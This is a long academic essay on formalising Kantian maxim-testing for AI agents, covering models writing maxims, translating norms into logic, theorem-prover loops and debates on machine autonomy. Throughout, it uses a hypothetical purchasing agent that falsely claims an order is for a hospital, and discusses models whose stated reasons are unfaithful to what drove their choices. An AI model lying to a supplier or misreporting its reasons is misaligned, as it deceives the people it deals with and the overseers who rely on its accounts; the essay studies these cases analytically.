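A language model has three tasks here, and it may do one well and another badly. Suppose it reads the log of the purchasing agent that lied to its supplier. It has to propose a maxim, such as "when my order is not for a hospital and the supplier ships hospital orders first, I will claim that it is for a hospital, to get priority". It has to translate that maxim into a logic such as FULL. It also has to supply background facts, such as that the supplier stops honouring hospital claims when fewer than half are true. The model could leave the lie out of the maxim, mistranslate the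 maxim so that buyers lie to someone other than the supplier, or choose facts that make the supplier too trusting.

### Sanwoolu's argument and Harry's oven

Sanwoolu's suggestion that transformers could stand in for human judgement concerns writing maxims. Transformers use self-attention, which weighs the words of a passage against one another. Humans and transformers both use "speak" and "down" to tell apart the two senses of "lies" in "Speak no lies" and "He lies down". Sanwoolu calls this functionally equivalent to judgement and infers that transformers could also bring acts under maxims.

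The inference is weak because the neighbouring words settle the meaning in those two sentences, whereas no word in the purchasing agent's log marks the message as a lie. A reader has to work that out from a delivery address and a customer record. Every transformer also has self-attention, including those that judge badly, so we cannot conclude from it that a particular model picks out the right facts.

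Sanwoolu also tried the idea on Gemini, Google's language model, in 2024. The prompt stated that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked Gemini to imagine itself as a Kantian, state Harry's maxim and decide whether it could be universalised. Gemini gave one maxim and, when asked for others, three more:

| Proposed maxim | Gemini's verdict |
|---|---|
| Use an inefficient oven to bake bread, even though it wastes energy | Fails |
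| Use whatever appliances are available, however inefficient, to achieve one's goals | Likely fails |
| Use the inefficient oven because one cannot afford a better one | Might pass or fail, depending on the framing |
| Use it this one time, while working towards a more sustainable solution | More likely to pass |

Sanwoolu finds a simulated sensitivity to context in the maxim about money and something like Kant's duty of self-improvement in the last maxim. But Gemini rejected the maxim about available appliances because of its consequences for innovation and resources, whereas a Kantian would have asked whether Harry could will a world without resources he may need himself. Sanwoolu also cautions that the answers come from statistical patterns and are not evidence of moral deliberation.

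The exchange shows that a model can write sentences in the form of a maxim and vary the act and the circumstances, but not that it can find the maxim Harry acted on. The prompt doesn't mention Harry's income or plans, so Gemini made up his poverty and good intentions. The prompt also included the morally interesting fact, that the oven was inefficient, whereas a record of Harry's kitchen might contain only a temperature and a number of kilowatt-hours. One exchange also can't establish an error rate, particularly when the story is too short to have a correct answer.

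Gemini's first verdict would also be wrong under the practical reading of Kant's test. If everyone used inefficient ovens, Harry could still bake bread, at least until energy ran short. The verdict relied on a conflict with a desire to have resources in future, which is not part of the maxim. A system that used the model only to propose maxims, and tested them with a logic, would avoid this mistake. It would still have to choose among four maxims, one of which contains the words "this one time", which could excuse almost anything.

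Sanwoolu suggests training models for the task by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's aims from its behaviour. For example, a system that watched a doctor prescribe for diabetes might infer the maxim "recommend a drug that treats the patient's condition without harming them". But a system that saw only the prices of Kant's two shopkeepers would infer the same maxim for both, even though their motives differ.

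### Deriving a principle is harder than applying one

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, measured a skill close to proposing a maxim. They gave models a moral scenario and an abstract value, such as loyalty or sanctity. Each model had to derive a precept for that situation, then decide whether a given action satisfied it. They call the derivation abductive because the model has to find something that would count as loyal, for example, in the circumstances, whereas applying the precept is deductive.

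The researchers tested 18 open models, excluding models trained to reason at length before answering. When the models had to write out the reasoning themselves, 17 of the 18 did worse at deriving precepts than at applying them. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored 80% on derivation and 98% on application, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 47% and 90%.

These scores are rough, because a smaller model graded the answers and agreed with human graders only 75% of the time on each task. It may also have graded derivations more strictly. Still, the gap is consistent with how Kantian systems work, where a human writes the maxims and a program tests them. Writing a maxim also takes more than deriving a precept, because a precept describes what someone ought to do, while a maxim describes what an agent is doing and why.

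### Whether models notice the facts that matter

A model writing the drone's maxim can mention the hospital next to the weapons factory only if it detects the hospital. Early datasets of norms in context did not test whether models could detect such circumstances. In Moral Stories, from 2020, human writers stated each character's situation, intention and action separately, and these three parts make up most of a maxim. NormBank, from 2023, recorded how norms vary with roles and settings that its annotators had already identified.

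In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found that such ready-made cases make the models look more capable than they are. In their first experiment, six models and a group of non-experts answered questions about 12 published stories, some of them from Moral Stories. The researchers kept the best human answer to each story, and 590 people then compared answers in pairs. Four of the models did better than the humans at identifying morally salient features, and none did worse. The margins were modest. GPT-4o had the largest, equivalent to winning about 58% of its comparisons with a human answer.

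For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios in which the relevant facts were buried among irrelevant ones. Several models now did significantly worse than the humans at finding them. So whoever wrote the published stories had already done part of the models' work by picking out the relevant facts, as the programmer does by telling the drone about the hospital.

Newer models seem to cope better with clutter. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 write the stories for a benchmark of 1,000 cases, then added emotional anecdotes, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. Eight models from 2026 listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the clutter, and a program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning, out of a maximum of 1. The models averaged between 0.80 and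 0.86, while lists for unrelated stories scored between 0.57 and 0.69. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a much smaller model from 2024, scored about as low as unrelated stories under several kinds of clutter. That model is also a transformer, so self-attention alone does not provide the skill that Sanwoolu attributes to it.

A high average can hide a serious omission, because the program matches each feature with its closest counterpart and averages the similarity scores. Suppose a model lists ten features of the drone's situation. When clutter is added, nine reappear with a similarity of 0.9, but the hospital is missing and its closest counterpart scores only 0.5. The average is still 0.86, as high as the best models scored in the study. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model could produce perfectly stable lists by giving the same generic answer every time.

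In both studies the researchers asked for the morally relevant features, but nobody asks a purchasing agent for them while it fills in an order form. An engineer could make the agent ask itself which features are morally relevant before every act. The agent would still have to decide which of the features it listed belonged in its maxim.

### Translating norms into logic

Most of the evidence on translation comes from law, where a text already states who must do what. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, used GPT-4.1 to translate 20 traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. The rules came from German court decisions about solid white lines. Their prompt takes the model through four stages:

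1. Identify who acts, what they do and how, under what conditions and with what exceptions, and list the facts that the rule takes for granted.
2. Describe the scene on the road.
3. Write the rule in Prolog and explain it briefly.
4. Put everything into a standard format.

GPT-4.1 translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly with this prompt. It got 12 right when it translated directly from ordinary English with 19 worked examples, and 11 when it started from a more controlled form of English. A difference of three or four rules could easily be due to chance.

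One traffic rule forbids drivers from using the oncoming lane when overtaking on a road with a solid white line. GPT-4.1 correctly distinguished overtaking from overtaking *by* using the oncoming lane. Goldman called this "by" relation level-generation. The prompt has no entry for the driver's purpose, because the traffic rules apply whatever the driver wants, but a maxim would need one.

The first stage also shows how a model might supply background facts. For the overtaking rule, GPT-4.1 listed that such a road has at least two lanes and that the line separates opposing traffic. But it also listed "The solid white line prohibits crossing", which is a norm. This is harmless in a program for traffic law, but a similar mistake would invalidate the result of Kant's test. If a model included "false promises are forbidden" among its facts about promising, the premises would already contain the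 verdict that the test is supposed to reach.

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, used language models to translate part of an Australian consumer code for telephone companies. Their logic has rules of the form "if these conditions hold, this is obligatory, permitted or forbidden", and some rules can override others. GPT-4o, after extra training on similar clauses, wrote 45 rules. Of these, 36 (80%) matched both the conditions and the conclusion of a rule in an expert translation, covering 69% of the expert's 52 rules.

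In the comparison with the expert translation, the models always chose correctly between the deontic operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. Their errors came mainly from choosing the atoms, the basic statements such as "the consumer consents" from which the rules are built. As with act types, the hard part was deciding how to divide up the situation.

A translation can also be wrong when every rule in it is correct. The code allows a company to close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has followed certain other clauses. One translation had four correct rules, each permitting closure in one of these cases, but it lost the meaning of "only" because no rule required the company to keep the complaint open otherwise. Checking the translation line by line would not reveal this omission.

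In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) used language models both to translate the European Union's data protection law into logic and to check the translations. One model wrote a scenario, a set of rules and a list of facts. Four others scored the scenario, the format of the rules, the logic and the legal content, and the first model revised its work until the average score passed 70 out of 100. Human reviewers picked 120 of the 400 samples that passed, choosing ones that seemed clear, and sorted them into good and bad cases. A legal expert then reviewed these cases.

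Some of the bad cases had coherent rules that ran without error but misstated the law. In one, a manufacturer hires an occupational health provider, which may lawfully process workers' medical data. The manufacturer's personnel department then asks for the workers' anxiety scores and medication. The rules treated the health programme as a single actor, so they extended the provider's exemption to the employer. A formalised maxim could fail in the same way if it doesn't distinguish who is acting.

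False facts also passed the checks. In another case, a customer of an online pharmacy leaves the box for marketing emails unticked, but the model's approved list of facts included the claim that her rights did not override the company's interest in sending the emails. Averaging the checkers' scores makes it easier for false facts to pass. If the legal checker gives a sample zero and the other three give it 95, it still passes with an average of 71.25.

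Nguyen and colleagues found the translations most reliable for laws with explicit triggering conditions. They were less reliable for absolute rights, narrow exceptions and violations that consist of failing to do something. This last weakness would affect maxims such as Karli's, of never helping anyone.

### Sending errors back from a theorem prover

A theorem prover can catch some of these mistakes automatically. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to translate moral principles and model-generated facts into Prolog for a solver to check. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024) had a model write axioms for Isabelle, the prover Singh used, and gave the model a list of its syntax errors to correct.

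Later systems also return failed proofs. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) describes a loop for explanations in general, not only moral ones:

1. The model translates an explanation into axioms and sketches a proof.
2. Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion from the axioms.
3. If it fails, the program returns the failed step to the model.
4. The model revises the explanation, for example by adding a missing premise, and the loop starts again.

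Systems for ordinary mathematical proof divide the work into smaller parts. *IsabeLLM* (2026) deletes facts and methods that the model has invented, and tries Sledgehammer, Isabelle's own proof-finding tool, on a failed proof before asking the model again. A separate program with a similar name, Isabellm, has the model propose one proof step at a time for Isabelle to accept or reject. Hou (2026) reports in *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* that Isabellm proved some statements Sledgehammer had failed to prove, and that it uses counterexamples to repair proofs. Finding a proof is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to automating Kant's test.

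Such a loop could help with the hospital lie. Suppose the model writes the premise that the supplier honours hospital claims only if at least half are true. Isabelle cannot derive a contradiction from this, because no premise specifies how many buyers would lie. The program returns the failed step, the model adds that only 10 of the 100 buyers are ordering for hospitals, and the proof succeeds.

But the model could also complete the proof with a false premise, that the supplier honours hospital claims only if *all* of them are true. This premise is too strong in the same way as Olson's B3. Isabelle would still accept the proof, which would be shorter than the one using the true premise. A loop that stops as soon as a proof succeeds does not favour the true premise over the stronger false one.

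Contradictory premises, like those apparently behind Singh's proof about joking, would be worse. Nitpick could detect them, but not the false premise about the supplier, because that premise is consistent.

### Checking what a formula means

In a proof checker such as Isabelle, a symbol means only what the definitions and axioms make it mean. Its name helps human readers, but if a programmer replaced `FalseClaim` with `f17` throughout a file, Isabelle would accept the same proof. A valid proof therefore shows that the verdict follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas describe what the purchasing agent did.

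Back-translation is one way to check whether a formula keeps the maxim's meaning. A second model, which has not seen the original maxim, translates the formula back into English, and somebody compares the two sentences. For example, the universal law that FULL produces from the hospital maxim might be back-translated as "everyone who wants priority falsely tells *someone* that their order is for a hospital". The original maxim was about lying to *the supplier*, so the comparison shows that the recipient of the lie has changed.

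Descriptive names can defeat this check. If the formula contains a predicate called `falseHospitalClaim`, the second model will probably write "falsely claims", even if no axiom makes the claim false. Replacing each name with its definition before the translation would help. The explanations in Zin and colleagues' system are a weaker safeguard, because the same model writes the rule and the explanation, and the explanation may describe the intended rule instead of the one the model wrote.

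Another check is to have several people or models formalise the same text independently and compare the results. Horner and colleagues report an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. None of their rules were identical, and only about 3% had the same meaning. After the coders agreed on a vocabulary, between 26% and 53% had the same meaning. Disagreement between two formalisations is therefore weak evidence that either is wrong. The experiment also makes GPT-4o's 80% harder to interpret, since that figure measures agreement with one expert translation, and other experts might have translated the text differently.

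Agreement can mislead as well, because copies of the same model may make the same mistake. It is more informative to compare how two formalisations classify particular cases, much as programmers test software. Suppose one model defines a false hospital claim as writing "hospital" on the form when the goods are going elsewhere. Another adds that the buyer must know where they are going:

| Test case | False claim on the first definition? | False claim on the second? |
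|---|---|---|
| A hospital orders for itself | No | No |
| The purchasing agent lies about an office order | Yes | Yes |
| A buyer misreads the record and writes "hospital" by mistake | Yes | No |

The definitions differ only when the buyer makes an honest mistake, so a human reviewer just has to decide whether that buyer did what the maxim describes, not whether anyone acted wrongly. But the method finds only differences that show up in the chosen cases. If nobody includes a buyer who misreads a record, the two definitions look equivalent.

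### Whether the stated maxim is the one acted on

A language model could write a maxim in good Kantian form and translate it perfectly into logic even if something other than that maxim had driven its choice. Its stated reasons would then be unfaithful, meaning that they don't match what produced the behaviour.

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons that language models gave before and after a decision. They used 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose whom to save. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds, half consequentialist (about outcomes, such as the number of lives) and half deontological (about duties or fairness, such as treating everyone equally).

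About 53% of the reasons were consequentialist when the models reasoned first, and about 62% when they decided first. The decisions changed too. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, the models averaged 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. A model that writes its maxim only after acting may therefore give a different principle from the one it would have reasoned with beforehand. Making an agent write its maxim first could also change what it does, which might be welcome if the agent is supposed to test its maxims before acting.

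The reasons given beforehand were also more closely related to the choices, which Samway and colleagues interpret as a sign that these reasons are more faithful. But the correlations compare whole models. Models that mention the number of lives more often also save the larger group more often, which does not show that the reason produced any particular choice. The researchers say they cannot establish causation, and they cite earlier evidence that models do not consistently base their answers on the reasoning they write.

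It is easier to show that something influenced a model's verdict without appearing in its stated reasons. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They preceded each post with a short, unrelated story, such as one about a foul smell. The stories moved the probabilities of the models' verdicts by as much as 28 percentage points on average, but the moral values in the models' written reasons did not vary significantly with the story.

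A maxim based on those reasons would leave out something that affected the verdict. The evidence is limited because Shaw and colleagues tested three small open models and GPT-4.1, and sorted the reasons into only five broad values. Fairness, for example, can support either side of a quarrel, so a model could change its verdict for a new reason and still appeal to fairness. Even so, the result qualifies an encouraging finding from Kilov and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, which used the same set of stories. Newer models' lists of relevant features stayed much the same, but a stable list does not guarantee that only the features on it affect the verdict.

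Researchers can also study a model's internals instead of relying on its explanations. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines 14 open models using pairs of nearly identical phrases, 73 of them moral, each ending in "is morally". In every model, the researchers found attention heads (small components that carry information between words) that influence the moral answer. When they copied a head's output from one phrase in a pair to the other, the answer shifted.

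Such an experiment can show that a head affects the answer, but not what the head responds to. It might respond to the morally important part of the phrase or only to the word "morally", so the researchers also showed each pair without that word. In a similar experiment on the purchasing agent, researchers might look for the component that represents the true destination of the goods and change it to see whether the agent still makes its claim.

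Testers who cannot look inside a model can still check a stated maxim by changing a fact and rerunning the decision, as with the purchasing agent's empty warehouse. A fluent model is therefore more useful than the conversation about Harry suggests, because it can propose many maxims for testers to check, and they can discard the false ones. Harry's four maxims also predict different behaviour. If he uses the old oven because he cannot afford a better one, he should replace it when he gets the money, but if his maxim is to use whatever appliance is available, he will keep using it.

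## Whether a formalisation supplied from outside undermines the agent's own deliberation

A language model learns from human writing how to propose maxims, and humans devise the tests that its proposals have to pass. Even an agent that wrote its own maxims would therefore reason with materials that came from people. Some philosophers think this prevents a machine from deliberating morally, that is, from working out for itself what it has reason to do. Others think it matters only for some of the materials, or not at all.

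### What a human can supply

In the case of the purchasing agent that lies to its supplier, humans could supply any of the following:

| Supplied | In the hospital case | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Act types such as "false claim" | Which type fits its act, and everything that follows |
| Background facts | The supplier honours hospital claims if at least half are true | Its maxim, and what would happen if everyone acted on it |
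| Maxim | "I will falsely claim that my order is for a hospital, to get priority" | Whether the maxim passes, and whether it is the agent's real maxim |
| Test | The Formula of Universal Law | Its maxim, the facts and the result |
| Verdict | "Never falsely claim that an order is for a hospital" | Whether a given order is a case of this |

An agent has the least left to deliberate about when it is supplied with a verdict. If the verdict bans false claims about hospitals, the agent only has to recognise such claims, and it would have no reason to extend the ban to false claims about schools.

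An agent given verdicts on many cases has more to work out for itself. Hooker and Kim describe the method of Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, whose programs learn from ethicists' judgements. In one case, a patient refuses a medicine that would make them a little more comfortable, and the program has to decide whether to notify an overseer. In Hooker and Kim's illustration, notifying scores 0 for avoiding harm, 1 for doing good and −2 for respecting autonomy, while not notifying scores 0, −1 and 2. The ethicists judge that the program should not notify. From such cases, the program works out a general principle about when to challenge a patient's decision. But it cannot conclude that the ethicists misjudged a case, because their judgements are its data.

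If a human supplies the maxim, its effect on the agent's deliberation depends on whether it is a description or an instruction. An auditor who tells the purchasing agent "you lied to get priority" is offering a hypothesis, which the agent could check against its plan. People often do this for each other, and it usually helps them deliberate. A programmer who instructs the agent to lie to get priority has already made the choice for it.

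Whoever supplies the background facts can determine the agent's verdict by leaving one out, as with Karli's false promise, even though supplying them seems harmless because people take most such facts on trust. An agent that can look for missing facts is less vulnerable to such omissions.

A vocabulary supplied from outside limits the rest of the agent's deliberation, even though it seems the least intrusive thing to supply. An agent without a type for "false claim" can't form the maxim that would fail the moral test, and it may never discover that the type is missing.

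### Self-legislation

Kant calls a will autonomous if it gives itself the law it acts on, and heteronomous if the law comes from elsewhere, such as a desire. A programmed rule seems by definition to come from elsewhere. Manna and Nath (2021) argue on this basis in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that a machine cannot be a Kantian agent.

A hypothetical imperative applies only to someone who wants a certain result, whereas a categorical imperative applies whatever anyone wants. Part of Manna and Nath's argument is that programs consist of "if-then" commands for reaching goals, so a programmer who encodes the categorical imperative turns it into a hypothetical one. This confuses conditions about the circumstances with conditions about what the agent wants. "If someone is drowning, help them" is a conditional rule, but it applies whatever the helper wants.

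Their argument about why the rule is there is stronger. They say programmers choose rules that will please users, so a machine that follows those rules serves the users' happiness and does not act from duty. But the reason for installing a rule need not be the reason for following it. Parents might teach a child honesty to impress the neighbours, and the child might grow up to be honest out of respect for other people.

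Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023) argue in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent* that machines lack an inner struggle. On their reading of Kant, moral reasoning requires a conflict between inclination and the moral law, and the capacity to turn one's own maxims into laws. Powers had counted the absence of conflict as an advantage, because a machine without weakness of will would do what it concluded it ought to do. Chakraborty and Bhuyan reply that an agent without inclinations never chooses the law over anything, and so has no will. They allow that a machine might acquire practical reason by learning, but would still deny that it was a moral agent and would hold its designers responsible for what it did.

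Kant's account of a perfectly good will makes it doubtful that temptation is essential to moral reasoning. Such a will never wants anything contrary to the law, so "ought" does not apply to it. But in a passage that Manna and Nath quote, Kant writes that it would stand "just as much under objective laws". An agent without temptations might therefore have no duties in Kant's sense and still reason morally.

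A machine may still face temptation. The purchasing agent expects to gain more from the lie than from an honest order, so a test that prohibits the lie conflicts with what it would otherwise prefer. Whether the agent resolves this conflict itself depends on how engineers build it. If a filter deletes the lie from its options, the agent doesn't have to resist lying.

Whether an agent struggles or is free has little to do with who wrote its formalisation. If machines lack struggle and freedom, an agent that wrote its entire formalisation itself would lack them too.

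### Tonkens's dilemma and White's answer

Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that building a Kantian machine is self-defeating. White restates the argument as a dilemma in *Autonomous Reboot*. If engineers fail, their machines will always need human direction. If they succeed, they will have made a rational being for use as a tool, and Kant forbids treating such beings merely as means. They would also owe the machine dignity and rights like those of humans, which Tonkens assumes machine ethicists do not want to grant.

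The dilemma rests on a conflict over reliability. Tonkens takes the aim of machine ethics to be a robot that always acts ethically, which engineers would achieve by having its rules determine everything it does. In his example, a military robot of this kind could not withhold fire after a sound order. A Kantian agent, by contrast, must be able to act wrongly, because part of the achievement of doing one's duty is that one could have done otherwise. So as humans supply more of the formalisation, the machine becomes more reliable but less like a Kantian agent.

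White accepts most of this but rejects the aim. White compares the makers of moral machines to parents, who may be liable for what their children do. Buyers can expect a tool to work perfectly from the first day, but nobody expects that of a child. White also argues that Kantian ethics requires engineers to create fully autonomous machines, and that people would have to extend human rights to the right kind of machine.

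According to White's history of the word "autonomy", the Greeks applied it to cities, which were autonomous when their members lived by customs suited to their own nature and surroundings. The "self" that gave the law was a community, so each citizen must have received most laws from other people. On this view, a supplied rule need not be foreign. But the comparison applies to a machine only if it belongs to the community in some real sense, for example by being able to contest or propose rules, and the purchasing agent has no say in its company's rules.

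White therefore avoids Tonkens's conflict by giving up the guarantee that the agent will behave well. A company is unlikely to accept this in a purchasing agent, or an army in a drone.

### Codifiability and the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons that also apply to other machines. The first is that nobody can codify moral judgement, that is, write it out as rules that someone without moral judgement could follow. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) identifies two premises behind this objection, that robots need step-by-step instructions and that moral judgement does not reduce to them. Purves and colleagues draw on philosophers to support the second premise, including Dancy and John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that no code captures what a virtuous person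 knows.

*Should we stop killer robots* questions the first premise, because some kinds of programming may not require anyone to state every principle. Language models seem to support this, since nobody wrote the rule by which a model picks out the hospital in a description of a bombing.

If so, the objection is more serious for formalisations that humans write than for those an agent learns. Kant's test partly avoids it because the test is a short procedure rather than a list of forbidden acts. However, Purves and colleagues observe that Kantians also need a good deal of judgement to formulate the maxim. If nobody can codify that judgement, humans can supply individual maxims but not a complete set of rules for writing them.

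The other objection would apply even to a machine that always made the correct choice. Most people would find something wrong with how a racist soldier acts if he kills out of hatred, even if he kills only legitimate targets. Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier, who is completely unmoved by moral reasons. They think taking something as a reason requires an attitude that a machine cannot have, such as a belief about what counts in favour of an act. They don't regard the objection as decisive, since a weapon that made far fewer moral mistakes than human soldiers might still be justified.

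Writing the word "hospital" into its maxim itself would not help an agent that could not take the patients' safety as a reason. But if a machine can act for reasons, it matters what humans supply. An agent given only the verdict "never falsely claim that an order is for a hospital" can only obey it. If it also has the facts and the test, it can refrain from lying because the lie would exploit other buyers' honesty.

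### Arguing about the axioms

Olson objects that most moral machines start from axioms supplied from outside, such as "do not harm", and cannot take part in moral argument about these axioms because they cannot criticise them. Such a machine can infer from "do not harm" that surgery is wrong, but it cannot treat this absurd result as a reason to doubt the axiom.

FULL avoids this problem because it has no axiom against harm, but the Formula of Universal Law is itself one of its axioms. Parfit used his thief with the very rare victim to show that something is wrong with this formula. Suppose FULL were given realistic facts about trust and found no contradiction in the thief's maxim. A person might then conclude that the test was faulty, but the program could only classify the theft as permissible. Olson's complaint about other systems therefore applies to FULL's test as well.

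No reasoner can question everything at once. Someone who rejects the formula because it excuses the thief is relying on the conviction that the theft is wrong. It would be unfair to require a machine to start from nothing, since no human does, but it is more reasonable to require that no part of its reasoning be permanently beyond question.

A program could do some of this if it had a list of clear cases as well as the test. If the test permitted a theft that was listed as wrong, the program could look for the smallest change that would restore consistency, such as rewording the maxim, revising a background fact, altering the test or dropping the case. Humans would have supplied both the cases and the test, but the agent would have to decide which to give up.

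### Placing the deliberation in the programmer

In their 2018 paper, Hooker and Kim avoid the problem by treating the human programmer as the agent. On this view, the machine has no deliberation to undermine, and the programmer may give it only rules that a human can ethically put into a machine.

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) apply this to a self-driving ambulance whose designer has written a separate siren rule for each route and time of day. Like the human ambulance driver, the designer has to test the general plan behind the narrow rules, which is to save time on every non-emergency trip.

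If a neural network controls the siren, the plan becomes "do whatever this network, trained in this way on this data, selects". The designer then has to find out what would happen if every ambulance followed this plan, which Hooker and Kim admit could be difficult when nobody can see how the network works.

The approach gets harder to apply as the machine makes more of the choices. Suppose the purchasing agent's programmer told it only to get the goods early, and the agent came up with the lie itself. The programmer's plan may be one that everyone could follow. If only the programmer counts as an agent, nobody acted on a maxim of lying, and the test can be applied only to the decision to release such a system.

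Sanwoolu also denies that machines are moral agents but wants the machine to apply the test. In James Moor's classification, which Sanwoolu uses, an explicit ethical agent represents moral principles and uses them to guide its behaviour, while a full ethical agent can also make and justify moral judgements. Sanwoolu thinks that only full ethical agents can be Kantian agents and that AI lacks the necessary freedom, but that a machine can simulate acting on maxims and testing them. Sanwoolu calls this making AI "morally constrained" without holding it morally accountable.

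On this view, a machine with a supplied test does not deliberate in Kant's sense, but alignment does not require it to. That seems right for the purchasing agent's supplier, who wants true claims and has no interest in the agent's freedom. But even a simulated test has to use a principle that guides the machine, because testing one maxim would not constrain a purchasing agent that acted on another.

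### Whether a truly autonomous machine would be ethical

Hooker and Kim also make a bolder claim in the 2019 article, which is that a truly autonomous machine could not act unethically. They argue as follows:

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are conditions that reasons have to meet in order to be coherent.
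4. Autonomous actions therefore cannot be unethical.

An action has a reason as well as causes. A hiccup has only causes, so it is not an action, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups is, even if the remedy is useless. Hooker and Kim regard the output of a neural network as merely a cause of what a robot does. To be autonomous, the robot would have to produce reasons of its own that could be put to the ethical test.

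If the argument works, giving a machine a test for its maxims is quite different from giving it the maxims. Hooker and Kim imagine a student who insists that 2 + 2 = 5 and calls this an autonomous choice. The student has misunderstood autonomy, and a teacher who corrects the sum does not reduce the student's autonomy. Giving a machine the Formula of Universal Law would be like teaching it arithmetic, but a machine that was given the reasons for its action would have no reasons of its own.

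The third step is hard to accept. A con artist who lies to get a widow's savings seems to act for a reason, and that reason explains his lie, but Hooker and Kim have to classify the lie as mere behaviour, like a hiccup. Like the buyer who wants to be the day's only liar, he might extend his reasons to anyone in his position without becoming incoherent. If his reasons are coherent, the test has moral content that a rational agent could reject, and a programmer who supplies the test supplies that content along with the logic.

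### The argument from upbringing

People also learn their moral vocabulary from others. Sanwoolu gives the example of a child who tells the truth because a parent has forbidden lying, and so does the right thing without understanding the principle behind it. Most such children become moral agents, using concepts and rules that other people gave them. Herman even holds that to be a moral agent, a person must be trained to notice morally significant features, through what she calls rules of moral salience. If a formalisation undermined deliberation merely by coming from outside, people could not deliberate.

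This refutes the objection from origins, but it does not show that a machine with supplied rules is deliberating. Sanwoolu's obedient child is not yet a moral agent, and growing up includes becoming able to revise what the parent taught.

Three versions of the purchasing agent show how much this matters. Each lacks a type for false claims, and each has told the supplier that an office order is for a hospital.

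- Version A goes on as before until a programmer adds the missing type.
- Version B finds that the supplier now honours its claims less often than it predicted. It looks for a difference between the claims, finds that some addresses are not hospitals, adds a type for false claims and tests its maxim again.
- Version C accepts whatever the last person said. The supplier persuades it on Monday that lying is wrong, and a sales manager persuades it on Tuesday that everybody lies.

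Only B resembles an adult who reconsiders their upbringing. C revises its views at least as easily, but its revisions do not depend on whether the arguments are good. So the ability to revise matters, as long as the revisions respond to reasons.

B began with a failed prediction, which is not a moral standard. People also revise their views when two things they were taught conflict, as honesty and loyalty do when a friend asks them to cover up a theft, and they use one part of their upbringing to criticise another. This suggests that supplying an agent with more can leave it more room to deliberate. An agent with several rules, some facts and a stock of cases may find that they conflict, which gives it a basis for doubt that an agent with a single rule lacks.

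Many adults never revise what they were taught, but we do not conclude from this that they cannot deliberate. Sanwoolu's example of a grocer helps to explain why. The grocer has charged fair prices for so long that he does so automatically, but his conduct still counts as moral because he can deliberate, even when he does not. By the same standard, an agent could routinely follow a supplied maxim and still be deliberating in the relevant sense if it would reconsider when given a good reason.

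Design may differ from upbringing in other ways. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that a moral agent must both respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, and that artificial agents normally fail to do both. A machine might respond correctly by deferring to human moral judgements, but it would not be responsible for its actions if it did. Gudmunsen thinks that some kinds of design could produce autonomous agents, but that artificial evolution is more promising.

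An evolved agent would not obviously deliberate better than an engineered one. Suppose an engineer wrote a program and an evolutionary process produced an identical one. Agents running the two programs would consider the same facts, find the same objections and make the same revisions. The programs' histories might affect who is to blame for a bad decision, but they could not make one agent better at deliberating than the other.

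### An agent that learns reasons from criticism

Humans can also supply reasons gradually, by criticising what an agent has done. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots are certain to make mistakes, so useful ones would have to interpret and respond to human expressions of blame. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) sets out a design for an agent that learns from such criticism.

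The design combines reinforcement learning with the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons. In Horty's logic, a default theory has three parts: a set of facts W, a set of default rules D, and an order of priority < among the rules. A default rule X → Y means that X is a reason for Y. Given a set of rules the agent might act on, a rule is binding if it meets three conditions:

- It is *triggered*, which means that the facts, together with the conclusions of the set, establish its premise.
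- It is not *conflicted*, so nothing in the facts or those conclusions contradicts its own conclusion.
- It is not *defeated*, so no triggered rule of higher priority contradicts it.

A set that contains exactly its own binding rules is a "proper scenario", and represents a choice that an ideal reasoner could make.

Baum and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which an agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent enters a square on the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in. The agent should learn two rules:

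- δ₁: if a person is on the bridge, wait.
- δ₂: if a person is drowning, rescue them.

The rules conflict when one person is drowning and another blocks the way across the bridge. Suppose the agent has learned both rules but no priority between them:

1. The environment labels the situation with both facts, a person on the bridge and a person drowning.
2. The program finds that no next move fits both rules, and adds to W that the agent cannot both wait and rescue.
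3. There are now two proper scenarios, one containing only δ₁ and the other only δ₂. The program picks one at random, say δ₁.
4. A "moral shield" removes the move towards the bridge. The agent chooses from the moves that remain, and stays where it is.
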